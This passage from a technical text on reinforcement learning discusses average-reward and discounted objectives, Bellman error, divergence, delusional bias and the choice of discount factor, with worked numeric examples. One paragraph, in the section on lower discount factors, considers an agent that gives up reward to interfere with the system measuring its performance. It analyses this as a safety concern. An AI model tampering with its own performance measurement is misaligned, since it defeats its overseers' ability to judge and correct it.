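The machine from the first section can serve as a check. Under the policy that runs it hard and repairs it, the machine works 80% of the time, so the average reward is $0.8 \times 3 - 0.2 \times 3 = 1.8$. Its discounted values at $\gamma = 0.8$ were 10 and 5. Weighted by the time spent in each state, they average 9, which equals $1.8/(1 - 0.8)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the average would be 18. Changing the discount factor multiplies this average by the same number for every policy, so it can't change which policy ranks highest.

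The identity applies to an objective, so it doesn't imply that algorithms which use discounting maximise average reward. Q-learning acts greedily on discounted values in each state, and the policy it finds can change with $\gamma$.

### How far the argument reaches

The title of their paper is stronger than their argument supports. Naik and colleagues exempt episodic tasks, where the sum of rewards over an episode is already an objective. In a continuing task, a designer who specifies $\rho$ also has an objective, and policy-gradient methods can maximise it over any set of parameters. Naik and colleagues object that it measures the wrong thing for an agent that runs indefinitely, but whether it does depends on the task. If a machine has a 10% chance of being scrapped after every step, discounting at $\gamma = 0.9$ reflects that chance, and the first steps should count for more.

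Long-run average reward also ignores any finite stretch of steps, so a policy can do badly for its first million steps without lowering its average. The average may also depend on the starting state. An agent that runs the machine gently but leaves it idle when broken averages 2.5 from a working start and 0 from a broken one, so the designer again needs to weight the starting states. Naik and colleagues assume conditions that exclude such cases.

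An explicit objective makes any two policies comparable, but it does not guarantee an optimal representable policy, although they also say it does. In the shared-action example with $w$ above 2/3, a softmax policy can bring the probability of action 1 arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it, so no softmax policy is best, though in practice the difference is negligible.

Algorithms for average reward predate this debate. Naik and colleagues trace the first in reinforcement learning to Anton Schwartz in 1993, and highlight RVI Q-learning, published in 2001, as a simple method with a convergence guarantee. RVI Q-learning subtracts an estimate of the average reward at each step instead of discounting. Naik and colleagues listed learning from other policies' data and learning from several steps at a time among the areas that needed work. Chen and colleagues' 2026 convergence analysis, discussed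 earlier, shows that the theory is still developing.

### Small Bellman errors and wrong values

Approximation causes a separate problem for a designer who wants accurate values. The true values are unknown, so the designer may instead train a network to make the Bellman error small. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) examines how well this works for a fixed policy, which has a single correct value function.

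Let $\Delta(s,a)$ be the value error, the amount by which an estimate exceeds the true value. Subtracting the Bellman equation for the true values from the one for the estimates gives the Bellman error:

$$\epsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s',a')\big].$$

The Bellman error compares the value error in one state with the value error in the next, so errors in the same direction mostly cancel. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an estimate that is 1 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of only 0.01, and an estimate that is 100 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of 1. Value errors of size 1 with random signs also give a Bellman error of about 1. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that when the average Bellman error over the states the policy visits is 1, the average value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

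(A large value error doesn't always lead to a bad policy. If every estimate is too high by the same amount, the ranking of actions is unchanged and a greedy agent behaves correctly.)

The upper limit of 100 holds only if the data cover every state the policy can reach. Suppose that the true values are all zero and that the only recorded transition leads from $s_0$ to $s_1$ with no reward. For any number $C$, estimating the value of $s_0$ as $C$ and the value of $s_1$ as $C/\gamma$ satisfies the Bellman equation exactly on these data, but only $C = 0$ gives the true values.

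Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on five simulated bodies, including a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah and a Humanoid. They trained neural networks to predict an expert policy's returns, using data from either the expert or increasingly noisy versions of it. Bellman residual minimisation adjusts both sides of the Bellman equation to bring them closer together. Fitted Q-evaluation adjusts only the left side and treats the right side as a fixed target that it updates periodically, as deep Q-learning does with its target network. In the table, Bellman errors are mean squared errors, and value errors are fractions of the average true value.

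| Task and data | Residual minimisation: Bellman error | Residual minimisation: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah, noise 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Humanoid, expert | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Humanoid, noise 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

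On HalfCheetah, adding noise to the data cut the Bellman error of residual minimisation by a factor of ten, while its value error rose from 3% to 50%. Fitted Q-evaluation had much larger Bellman errors but more accurate values on every noisy dataset. The simulator and the expert were both deterministic, so the penalty that random next states add to squared residuals can't explain the difference. A more likely cause is that residual minimisation can alter its own targets. It can reduce the loss by changing the estimate for a state with no data, without learning anything about the reward.

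Missing data can also make fitted Q-evaluation inaccurate. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, its value error reached 0.40 at noise level 0.4. Its training loss predicted accuracy no better than the Bellman error did. However, with data from the expert, Bellman error and value error were strongly correlated among networks trained by the same method. A developer can therefore reasonably use the Bellman error to follow one method's progress on such data, but not to choose between methods.

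### Minimising the residual or maximising the return

Designers usually want accurate values only as a means to a high return. Geist, Piot and Pietquin (2016), in *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?*, compared the two aims using the same set of policies. One algorithm maximised the average value over chosen states. The other minimised the average of $(TV^{\pi})(s) - V^{\pi}(s)$, the most that the policy's value in $s$ could increase by changing a single action there.

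This residual is zero in every state only for a Bellman-optimal policy. When it is positive somewhere, the formula for the shortfall in terms of the optimal policy's visits gives

$$J^{*} - J(\pi) \le \sum_s d^{\pi^{*}}(s)\,\big[(TV^{\pi})(s) - V^{\pi}(s)\big].$$

A small residual therefore ensures a high return only if it is small in the states that an optimal policy visits. In the $s_0$/$x$ example where "good" gives a reward of 2, the policy "L and bad" has a residual of 0 in $s_0$ and 2 in $x$. If the residual is measured only in $s_0$, it is already at its minimum, although the policy's return is 1 instead of 1.8. Gradient ascent on $J$ can get stuck at the same policy, but $J$ is lower for that policy than for the best one, whereas the residual in $s_0$ is 0 for both.

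Geist and colleagues ran both algorithms, one maximising value and the other minimising the Bellman residual, on 100 randomly generated MDPs with 30 states, four actions, and two possible next states for each action. They used exact gradients and set $\gamma$ to 0.99. With all states weighted equally, maximising value reduced the shortfall more effectively, and the residual sometimes grew while the policy improved. The two algorithms did about equally well when the weights matched the optimal policy's own visits, which a designer wouldn't normally know. In a further test, they measured performance from a single start state and shifted the training weights in steps from the ideal ones towards that state. Residual minimisation got steadily worse until it no longer improved on the initial policy, while value maximisation was unaffected.

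This is good evidence against the residual as an objective, but weaker evidence that return maximisation is safe with any start distribution, because almost any policy visits most of the states in a small MDP with random transitions. The chain analysed by Agarwal and colleagues, where the gradient nearly vanishes, has no random transitions to carry a policy to distant states.

### Projected fixed points

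Deep Q-learning doesn't minimise the Bellman error directly, since it fits its network to the result of applying $T$ to earlier estimates. In the simplest version of this approach, the estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features of the state and action. Fitting is then a projection $\Pi$, which picks the representable function with the smallest squared error on the training data. If the procedure settles, it does so at a projected fixed point,

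$$Q = \Pi T Q .$$

With a table, $\Pi$ changes nothing, so the fixed point is the ordinary Bellman fixed point. Otherwise the procedure may never converge, because $T$ and $\Pi$ limit different measures of error. $T$ reduces the largest error in any state, and $\Pi$ never increases the average squared error on the data, but applying them together may increase both.

Two states with one action each are enough to show it. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and there are no rewards, so both true values are 0. Let the estimates be $\theta$ for state 1 and $2\theta$ for state 2. Setting $\theta = 0$ gives the exact answer. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the target for both states is $0.9 \times 2\theta = 1.8\theta$. If the data contain both states equally often, the least-squares fit is

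$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \frac{1 \times 1.8\,\theta + 2 \times 1.8\,\theta}{1^2 + 2^2} = 1.08\,\theta .$$

Each round increases the error by 8%, so after 100 rounds it is about 2,200 times its initial size. If the data instead reflect how often the process visits each state, almost all of them come from state 2, the fit is $\theta_{\text{new}} = 0.9\,\theta$, and the estimates converge. The two cases have the same features and true values and differ only in how the data are weighted.

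With several actions, the greedy policy changes along with the estimates, which makes it harder to keep the data representative. Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008) proved in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* that Q-learning with linear features converges if the features of greedy actions are small enough, on average, compared with those of the actions in the data. The required margin grows with $\gamma$. If all actions have features of the same length, the condition can hold only for $\gamma$ below about 0.71, and they expect real problems will seldom satisfy it. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (2026) also attributes the loss of the contraction mainly to the difference between the exploring and greedy policies.

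Removing estimates from the targets doesn't fully solve the problem. In *The Divergence of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Value-Iteration and Function Approximation*, Fairbank and Alonso (2011) constructed cases in which learning diverges under a greedy policy even with TD(1) and Sarsa(1), which learn from complete observed returns. When a projected fixed point and a minimiser of the Bellman error both exist, either can give the more accurate values. *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (2026) cites small examples of both outcomes by Bruno Scherrer.

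### Delusional bias

Even if Q-learning converges, its policy may be worse than the best one it can represent. Let $\gamma = 0.9$. In state $x$, action 1 gives a reward of 0.3 and ends the process, while action 2 gives no reward and leads to $y$. In $y$, action 2 gives a reward of 1 and action 1 gives none, and both end the process. Taking action 2 in both states gives a discounted return of 0.9 from $x$. But suppose the features allow the estimate for action 2 to exceed the estimate for action 1 in $x$ or in $y$, but never in both.

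Q-learning sets the target for action 2 in $x$ to 0.9 times the highest estimate in $y$. If the estimate for action 2 in $y$ is close to 1, this target is close to 0.9. The target depends on taking action 2 in $y$, but any representable policy that takes action 2 in $x$ must take action 1 in $y$, and so earns nothing. The best representable policy takes action 1 in $x$ and earns 0.3.

Tyler Lu, Dale Schuurmans and Craig Boutilier described this error in 2018 and named it delusional bias. *ConQUR* (2020) repeats their main example, in which the optimal policy takes the second action in every state but isn't representable. The best representable policy is worth 0.5, but Q-learning with some random exploration converges to a policy worth 0.3 for a range of rewards and discount factors. When Q-learning raises its estimate for the second action in one state, the change in shared parameters lowers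 its estimate for the later action that justified the increase.

*Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020) reports that alternating between estimating values and acting greedily on them can fail even when the class contains the optimal policy and can represent that policy's values exactly. It also describes earlier work on policy gradients showing that the best representable policy is always a point where learning can stop if the gradient comes from complete observed returns, but may not be if it comes from estimated values. An observed return always comes from one actual policy, so it can't combine incompatible choices. These results are a strong reason to judge approximate policies by $J$, even when an algorithm uses Bellman equations to find them.

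### Do Q-learning's errors grow with the length of the task?

Each Q-learning target contains the next state's estimate, errors included, so small errors can add up over a long task. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, isolated this effect with a simulated combination lock made of 256 to 4,096 states in a row. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the first state. Every step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the end. They compared ordinary deep Q-learning with a 64-step version, whose targets add up 64 observed rewards before using an estimate. Training errors were similar, but the ordinary version had much larger value errors, which were largest far from the goal. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

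They also trained existing methods on up to a billion recorded transitions from four difficult simulated robot tasks. None of the four methods solved all the tasks, even with a thousand times more data than usual. All four failed completely on the hardest task, which involves moving eight cubes. Q-learning's errors can't be the whole explanation, because one of the methods only imitated the data and learned no values. In the clearest comparison, between two versions of the same algorithm with identical networks, multi-step targets alone improved performance on many of the tasks. On the cube task, however, the agent also needed a policy that first chose a subgoal and then the actions to reach it.

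Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, give the arithmetic for a fixed policy in a deterministic task without discounting. If $e_t$ is the Bellman error at step $t$ of a task with $H$ steps, the value error at the start is

$$\Delta_0 = e_0 + e_1 + \dots + e_{H-1},$$

provided the final value is exact. With 400 steps and errors of size 0.1, the sum is typically about 2 if the errors are independent, and 40 if they all have the same sign. In the first case, the value error grows with the square root of the task's length.

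In their own lock experiment, the value error of one-step learning increased by three orders of magnitude when the number of states rose from 512 to 4,096. The square-root rule predicts a factor of about 2.8 if the training loss stays the same. The experiment therefore supports the claim that long tasks are harder for Q-learning, but it does not support the square-root rule. The error may have grown faster than predicted because the training loss also rose or because the errors were strongly correlated.

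Multi-step targets include the rewards of whatever actions the recorded agent took, so a good first action looks bad if poor ones followed it. When Xu and colleagues replaced a small share of the recorded actions with wrong ones, leaving 88% of the 64-step sequences intact, the 64-step method failed. Their remedy extends a target through a recorded action only if the action's current estimated value is at least as high as that of the best of several actions sampled from a policy that imitates the data. On the lock, this method had smaller errors than both alternatives at every length. It averaged 74% success over six groups of simulated robot tasks, compared with 49% for the best fixed-length method. About 77% of its targets covered only one step, so its advantage came from choosing which targets to extend. It relies on the network's ranking of actions, so a wrong ranking could cause it to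 extend the wrong targets.

*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) keeps the one-step target and adds a penalty. Acting optimally now can't be worse on average than following recorded actions for a while and then acting optimally, so the method penalises estimates that violate this inequality. It needs no extra network evaluations, but in a random environment a single lucky sequence can make a correct estimate appear to violate the inequality. The method averaged 62% on Xu and colleagues' six groups of tasks.

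Lowering $\gamma$ also limits the build-up of errors, since those more than about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead count for little, but it can cause a different failure. In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) trained agents on a chain of 50 states with rewards only at the ends. Agents that stored a separate value for each state performed well at every discount factor. When neighbouring states shared features, performance collapsed below some value of $\gamma$, even though the features could represent the correct values exactly. Multiplying the rewards by 100 didn't help, so small differences between the values of actions weren't the cause in themselves. Van Seijen and colleagues attribute the collapse to how much those differences vary across states. At $\gamma = 0.5$, a reward 40 steps further away is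 worth about a trillion times less, so a tiny fitting error near the goal can outweigh the differences between actions at the far end of the chain.

### Telling the failures apart

Most of these failures leave the training loss looking normal. A developer who can run the current policy can get better evidence by directly comparing the returns it collects with the values the network predicts.

| Failure | Typical sign | Useful test |
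|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable weighting of states | Two policies change places when the start states change | Report returns separately for each group of start states |
| Bellman error that hides value error | Low loss, but predictions far from observed returns | Run the policy from recorded states and compare |
| Divergence | Estimates exceed the largest possible return | Retrain on data closer to the current policy's visits |
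| Delusional bias | Stable estimates, but a poor policy for that network | Start from a better policy and see whether Q-learning abandons it |
| Build-up of errors over long tasks | Prediction errors grow with the number of steps left | Retrain with multi-step targets |
| Discount factor too low for the features | Good actions near rewards, poor ones far away | Raise $\gamma$, or try a table on a small version of the task |

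Different problems can produce the same signs, so the developer may need to run more than one test. For example, a network with delusional bias may also predict returns that the agent never collects. If multi-step targets make performance worse, that suggests the data contains poor actions, but errors may still be building up as well.

A developer with only logged data can't compare the network's predictions with the current policy's returns. Fujimoto and colleagues' result on missing transitions means that no statistic computed from an incomplete log can rule out a large value error. If the policy reaches states missing from the log, the developer has to collect data there or accept that the network's values are partly guesses.

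## Choosing the discount factor

A policy is optimal only relative to a particular $\gamma$, whichever criterion the designer adopts. Changing $\gamma$ can change what the agent should do, and it affects how easily the agent can learn to do it. The value that suits the task may make learning harder.

### How γ changes the best behaviour

Naik and colleagues illustrate the effect with an MDP that has a single decision. In state 0 the agent can go left for an immediate reward of 1, or right for a reward of 2 that arrives later. Every other state has one action, and both routes lead back to state 0, where the agent chooses again. Suppose that both loops take $n$ steps and that the 2 comes $d$ steps after the 1 would have come. Then

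$$V_{\text{left}}(0) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^n}, \qquad V_{\text{right}}(0) = \frac{2\gamma^d}{1-\gamma^n}.$$

The denominators are equal, so going right is better when $2\gamma^d > 1$, that is, when

$$\gamma > 2^{-1/d}.$$

Naik and colleagues place the reward of 2 "after five time steps". If the choice itself counts as the first step, this reward comes four steps later than the reward of 1 would have, and the threshold discount factor is 0.841. If the two rewards are five steps apart, the threshold is 0.871.

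With five-step loops and a delay of four steps, going left is worth 1.49 and going right 1.22 at $\gamma = 0.8$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, going left is worth 2.44 and going right 3.20. The best action changes from left to right at the same discount factor under both Bellman optimality and expected discounted return, because every state leads back to state 0 and the start-state distribution cannot change which action is best there.

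In the machine example, the two criteria respond to $\gamma$ at different points. Solving it for every $\gamma$ gives three Bellman-optimal policies.

| $\gamma$ | If working | If broken |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.444 | Run hard | Leave idle |
| 0.444 to 0.545 | Run gently | Leave idle |
| Above 0.545 | Run gently | Repair |

Repair costs 3 now and earns 2.5 on every later step. In general, paying $c$ now for a gain of $g$ on every later step is worthwhile when $g\gamma/(1-\gamma) > c$, or

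$$\gamma > \frac{c}{c+g},$$

which for the repair is $3/5.5 \approx 0.545$. If the machine always starts in working order, the change at 0.545 makes no difference to $J$, because a machine that runs gently never breaks. A designer who wants Bellman optimality has to get $\gamma$ right for the broken state too.

An agent that solves the Bellman equation exactly can still be short-sighted. At $\gamma = 0.8$, value iteration on the two-loop MDP converges to the exact fixed point, and the greedy agent goes left every time. Over 1,000 steps it collects a total reward of 200, whereas going right would collect 400. More sweeps or data would not help, because the values are already correct for this $\gamma$. Bellman optimality requires the best action in every state for the stated $\gamma$, so a policy that is Bellman-optimal for a low $\gamma$ is short-sighted in every state.

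### Effective horizons

A discount factor is easier to interpret when converted to an effective horizon or a half-life. The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is the sum of all the weights $\gamma^t$. The half-life, $\ln(1/2)/\ln\gamma$, is the delay at which a reward counts half as much as an immediate one.

| $\gamma$ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Weight of a reward 100 steps away |
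|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 0.90 |

Over a third of the total weight lies beyond the effective horizon, so the horizon is not a cut-off. The half-life is more useful in the two-loop MDP, because the agent waits for the reward of 2 exactly when the half-life exceeds the delay. A smaller later reward requires a higher $\gamma$. If the later reward were only 1.1, waiting four steps for it would require $\gamma$ above $1.1^{-1/4} \approx 0.976$.

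Both numbers count steps, so their meaning depends on how long a step lasts. A controller that acts ten times a second with $\gamma = 0.99$ has an effective horizon of ten seconds. If an engineer raises the rate to 100 actions a second without changing $\gamma$, the horizon shrinks to one second. Keeping it at ten seconds requires a $\gamma$ of about 0.999. Pitis compares this to the difference between annual and monthly interest rates, and notes that raising $\gamma$ from 0.990 to 0.991 adds over 10% to the value of a constant reward stream.

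### Blackwell optimality

When a task has no natural discount factor, a designer might look for a Blackwell-optimal policy, which is Bellman-optimal for every $\gamma$ from some threshold up to 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has such a policy.

The proof compares the values of two deterministic policies in one state. By the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, each value is a ratio of two polynomials in $\gamma$, so their difference is either zero everywhere or zero at finitely many discount factors. A finite MDP has finitely many states and deterministic policies, so there is some $\bar\gamma < 1$ above which the ranking of policies in each state stays the same. A policy that is optimal for one discount factor between $\bar\gamma$ and 1 is therefore optimal for all of them, which makes it Blackwell-optimal.

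Below the threshold, the best action may change several times. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) gives an example with three actions. Action A gives a reward of 1 immediately. Action B gives 6 after one step and −8 after two, so its value is $6\gamma - 8\gamma^2$. Action C gives 8/3 after one step and −16/9 after two. B is best between $\gamma = 0.25$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, and A is best outside that range, except that C ties with it at exactly $\gamma = 0.75$. An engineer who tested only 0.2 and 0.6 would find that A was best both times and could wrongly conclude that the discount factor didn't matter. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that which of two policies is better can switch any number of times, at any chosen values of $\gamma$, if the MDP has enough states.

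A is optimal for every $\gamma$ above 0.5, but it ties with C at 0.75, so a program that solves the problem at 0.75 may return C, which isn't Blackwell-optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik therefore define the Blackwell discount factor as the point beyond which every Bellman-optimal policy is also Blackwell-optimal. In this example, it is 0.75.

Blackwell-optimal policies also earn the highest average reward, but a policy with the highest average reward may not be Blackwell optimal, because rewards over any finite number of steps don't affect the long-run average. A, B and C all end in a state with zero reward, so each averages zero per step, although their undiscounted totals are 1, −2 and 0.89. *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) uses a two-state process in which every policy averages −1 and maximizing discounted return selects the best policy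 only when $\gamma$ is above $10/11$.

A simple two-state process has the same threshold. In state 1, a quick action gives a reward of 10 and moves the agent permanently to state 2, where the reward is −1 at every step. A slow action gives a reward of 5 and moves the agent to state 2 with probability 1/2. Repeating the slow action until the agent leaves state 1 also yields 10 on average, but takes two steps on average instead of one, which postpones the losses by one step. Without discounting, the slow action is therefore better by 1. Below $\gamma = 10/11 \approx 0.909$, the delay in receiving the 10 outweighs this advantage, and the quick action is better.

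### Bounding and learning the threshold

A designer who knew the Blackwell discount factor could solve an ordinary discounted problem just above it. Naik and colleagues object that the threshold depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the designer rarely knows in advance. Grand-Clément and Petrik give a bound that needs no assumption about that. If all rewards and transition probabilities are fractions with a common denominator $m$, and no reward has a numerator larger than $r$ in size, the threshold is below

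$$1 - \frac{1}{2N^{N/2+2}(K+1)^N}, \qquad N = 2|S|-1, \quad K = 2|S|\,r\,m^{2|S|}\,4^{|S|}.$$

Two policies have equal values where a certain polynomial in $\gamma$ equals zero. That polynomial is also zero at $\gamma = 1$, and its coefficients become integers after multiplication by a power of $m$. Distinct roots of such a polynomial can't be arbitrarily close together, so the largest $\gamma$ below 1 at which the two policies have equal values must be at least some minimum distance from 1.

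For the machine, $|S| = 2$, $m = 4$ and $r = 12$, so the bound is about $1 - 1.4 \times 10^{-18}$, while the true threshold is 0.545. Double-precision arithmetic rounds the bound to exactly 1, so standard software can't use it even for two states. The bound is useful mainly for theory. The number of digits needed to write it grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so linear programming can find a Blackwell-optimal policy in polynomial time. Grand-Clément and Petrik expect that tighter bounds are possible.

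Dewanto and Gallagher note that setting $\gamma$ extremely close to 1 also fails numerically. In the process with quick and slow actions, a $\gamma$ of $1 - 10^{-9}$ gives both actions values near −1 billion that differ by about 1. Adjacent single-precision numbers of that size are 64 apart, so rounding removes the difference. Dewanto and Gallagher's algorithm instead maximises average reward first. Once that has converged, it improves the rewards collected before the process settles, while a penalty keeps the average from falling.

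A designer who has only data may also be unable to tell which policy is best. In *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, Boone and Tuynman (2025) consider two policies with average rewards of 2 and $2+\theta$, where $\theta$ is the only unknown. The first policy also collects a higher early reward. It is best if $\theta$ is zero or negative, and the second is best if $\theta$ is positive. No finite amount of noisy data can show that $\theta$ is exactly zero rather than very slightly positive.

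The threshold is equally unstable. If the early advantage is worth 1, a gain of $\theta$ per step outweighs it only when $\gamma > 1/(1+\theta)$. At $\theta = 0.001$ the threshold is 0.999, and it approaches 1 as $\theta$ shrinks. At $\theta = 0$ there is no later gain, so this requirement on $\gamma$ no longer applies.

Boone and Tuynman show that an algorithm can still learn a Blackwell-optimal policy, in the sense that its probability of recommending a wrong policy falls to zero. After $t$ steps, their method treats differences smaller than about $t^{-1/4}$ as ties. Estimation errors typically shrink faster, like $t^{-1/2}$, so true ties remain within the tolerance while real differences eventually exceed it. The method requires every state to be reachable from every other.

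Knowing when to stop learning is harder. Boone and Tuynman call a policy "Bellman optimal" if it satisfies the optimality equations for average reward and for early gains relative to that average. A learner can stop with a guaranteed level of confidence only if the MDP has exactly one such policy, whether the aim is the highest average reward or Blackwell optimality. If several policies are Bellman optimal, a designer may therefore have the right policy but never be able to certify it.

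### Reasons to choose a lower γ

A long horizon adds noise. If each reward carries independent noise with a variance of 1, the discounted return has variance

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{2t} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2},$$

which is about 5 at $\gamma = 0.9$, 50 at 0.99 and 500 at 0.999. Suppose two actions differ only in their next reward. The difference in their returns is the same at each $\gamma$, but the number of episodes needed to detect it grows about tenfold with each extra nine. Grand-Clément and Petrik mention variance control in policy-gradient methods as one reason to treat $\gamma$ as an artificial parameter.

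A lower $\gamma$ can also make an agent less likely to act on errors in an estimated model. Suppose actions A and B each lead, with probability 50%, to a state that gives a reward of 1 on every later step, and otherwise to a state that gives no reward. A also gives an immediate reward of 1, so it is better at every $\gamma$. The designer doesn't know the probabilities and estimates them from 100 trials of each action. The good state is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ at the time of the choice, which is 9 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 99 at $\gamma = 0.99$. If B reaches it in two more trials than A, B's estimated future reward at $\gamma = 0.99$ is 1.98 higher than A's, which outweighs A's immediate reward. An agent that plans with $\gamma = 0.99$ would choose B for about 42% of such datasets, compared with about 5% at $\gamma = 0.9$.

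Here a lower $\gamma$ acts as a regulariser, a restriction that limits how closely an agent fits noise. Like other regularisers, it can also make the agent miss real differences. If B truly reaches the good state 60% of the time, it is better by 8.9 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Planning with $\gamma = 0.99$ selects B for about 89% of datasets, while planning with $\gamma = 0.9$ selects it for only 42%. The best planning $\gamma$ depends on how much data the designer has, and it should rise as the estimates improve.

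Even with perfect knowledge, a lower $\gamma$ can suit the real objective better. Van Seijen and colleagues distinguish the measure an agent optimises from the measure by which people judge it. In their examples, the agent maximises discounted return but is scored on its undiscounted reward over the first 12 steps. In one task, a small early penalty leads to a large later reward, and a high $\gamma$ scores better. In another, an agent with a high $\gamma$ heads for a large distant reward before a small nearby one and runs out of time, while an agent with a low $\gamma$ collects both. In a third, wind may blow the agent into a penalty, and an intermediate $\gamma$ best balances that risk against a long detour. No fixed $\gamma$ attains the maximum score in this third task, because the best action depends on how many steps remain.

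A designer may also shorten the horizon for safety. Suppose an agent can give up 1 unit of reward to interfere with the system that measures its performance, and would then receive an extra 0.1 on every later step. By the formula for $c$ and $g$, interfering increases its discounted return only when $\gamma$ is above $10/11$, so an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ has no incentive to do it. The agent also has no incentive to do legitimate maintenance with the same initial loss and later gains, because both are discounted in the same way. A supervisor could restore the incentive for maintenance by rewarding it immediately, based on their own judgement of its future value. The supervisor then does the long-term planning, so the outcome depends on how well they can recognise useful and harmful steps. A low $\gamma$ also doesn't protect against interference that increases the agent's return within the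 shorter horizon.

### Reasons to choose a higher γ

When rewards are sparse, heavy discounting leaves almost no signal in most states, as in the 50-state chain described earlier that van Seijen and colleagues tested. The minimum workable $\gamma$ in that chain rose as the shared features covered more states. Adding 100 to every value made the differences between actions tiny in relative terms but changed performance little.

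To test their explanation that these differences vary too much from state to state, they trained agents on the logarithms of the values. At $\gamma = 0.5$, rewards of 1 at distances of ten and eleven steps have values of about 0.00098 and 0.00049. A network fitted to ordinary values can easily miss that difference, but the logarithms differ by 0.69, just as they do for distances of one and two steps. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the method first adds a small constant, which limits how small a value the agent can distinguish. Averaging logarithms of random returns would give estimates that are too low, so the method does part of the averaging on the ordinary scale.

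With this change, the agents did well on the chain at every discount factor. Van Seijen and colleagues also tried values of $\gamma$ from 0.84 to 0.99 on six Atari games. Ordinary deep Q-learning did best at 0.99, an effective horizon of 100 steps, and the logarithmic version did best at 0.96, an effective horizon of 25 steps. Much lower values, such as 0.5, did not improve results further. So a designer who wants a short horizon may need to change the learning method as well as $\gamma$.

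The discount factor is also harder to choose in environments that mix slowly. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step where it is, and a region that gives 2 per step lies 100 unrewarded steps away. Moving yields a higher discounted return when $2\gamma^{100} > 1$, or $\gamma > 0.9931$. If the journey takes 1,000 steps, the threshold is 0.99931. A discount factor that works in a small version of a task can therefore be too low in a larger version.

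In *Continual Learning In Environments With Polynomial Mixing Times*, Riemer, Raparthy and colleagues (2021) study how quickly this problem grows. A policy's mixing time is the number of steps before the states it visits settle into their long-run frequencies. For a broad class of environments that can be scaled up, they prove that the optimal policy's mixing time grows at least as fast as some power of the number of states. They argue that practical algorithms update long before the mixing time has passed, and so favour behaviour that works in the part of the environment the agent has just seen.

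They measured the effect with trained policies for seven Atari games, treating the games as regions of one large environment and switching between them at random. The number of steps needed to estimate the average reward to within 10% grew in proportion to both the number of games and the time spent on each. For a common test with six games and 50 million steps per game, they extrapolated that the estimate would take about 5 billion steps, or 15 billion to get within 5%.

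These figures describe how long it takes to measure a policy's average reward. They don't mean that the agent needs an effective horizon of billions of steps. In these experiments, the games change on a schedule that the agent can't influence, so looking beyond the current game would not improve its choice of action.

The same reservation applies to their training experiment, in which an agent moved through a three-dimensional grid towards goals that changed at fixed intervals. With many goals and long intervals between changes, it did little better than an agent choosing at random. But it received a reward of 1 for every step towards the goal, so the right actions were optimal even with $\gamma = 0$. The agent failed because long training on one goal interfered with what it had learned about others. The case for a high $\gamma$ in slowly mixing environments therefore depends on tasks like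 the 100-step journey, where the agent's own choices have distant consequences.

### Keeping plans consistent over time

With a constant $\gamma$, an agent's preference between two future rewards doesn't change just because they get closer. Suppose it can choose between a reward of 1 in $k$ steps and a reward of 2 in $k+4$ steps. The present values are $\gamma^k$ and $2\gamma^{k+4}$, and the ratio of the second to the first, $2\gamma^4$, doesn't depend on $k$. An agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ plans to wait for the 2 and still prefers to wait when the 1 becomes available, while an agent with $\gamma = 0.8$ plans to take the 1 and does so.

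Hyperbolic discounting lacks this property. One common form gives a reward $t$ steps away a weight of $1/(1+t)$. Ten steps before the choice, the rewards of 1 and 2 are worth $1/11 \approx 0.09$ and $2/15 \approx 0.13$, so the agent plans to wait. When the choice arrives, they are worth 1 and 0.4, and the agent takes the reward of 1. The preference reverses three steps before the choice, although the agent has learned nothing new.

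The Bellman equation uses a single value for each next state, which assumes that the continuation that looks best now will still look best when the agent gets there. A hyperbolic discounter that re-evaluates its plans violates that assumption. It could follow its original plan by including the time since the plan began in its state, but then its policy would no longer depend only on the state of the environment. Hyperbolic weights also add up to infinity, so a constant reward has infinite value. Naik and colleagues conclude that hyperbolic discounting applies only to episodes of finite length.

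Consistency alone does not require a constant $\gamma$. Pitis derives the form of an agent's utility from seven axioms. Four are the usual conditions for representing preferences over uncertain outcomes by expected utility. The fifth is the indifference, mentioned earlier, between policies that produce the same process. The sixth, dynamic consistency, requires an agent to rank plans for later steps the same way just before an action and just after it, when the next state is still unknown. The seventh requires the effect of changing a plan at step $n$ to disappear as $n$ grows.

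From these axioms Pitis obtains

$$U(s,a,\Pi) = R(s,a) + \Gamma(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}\big[U(s',\Pi)\big],$$

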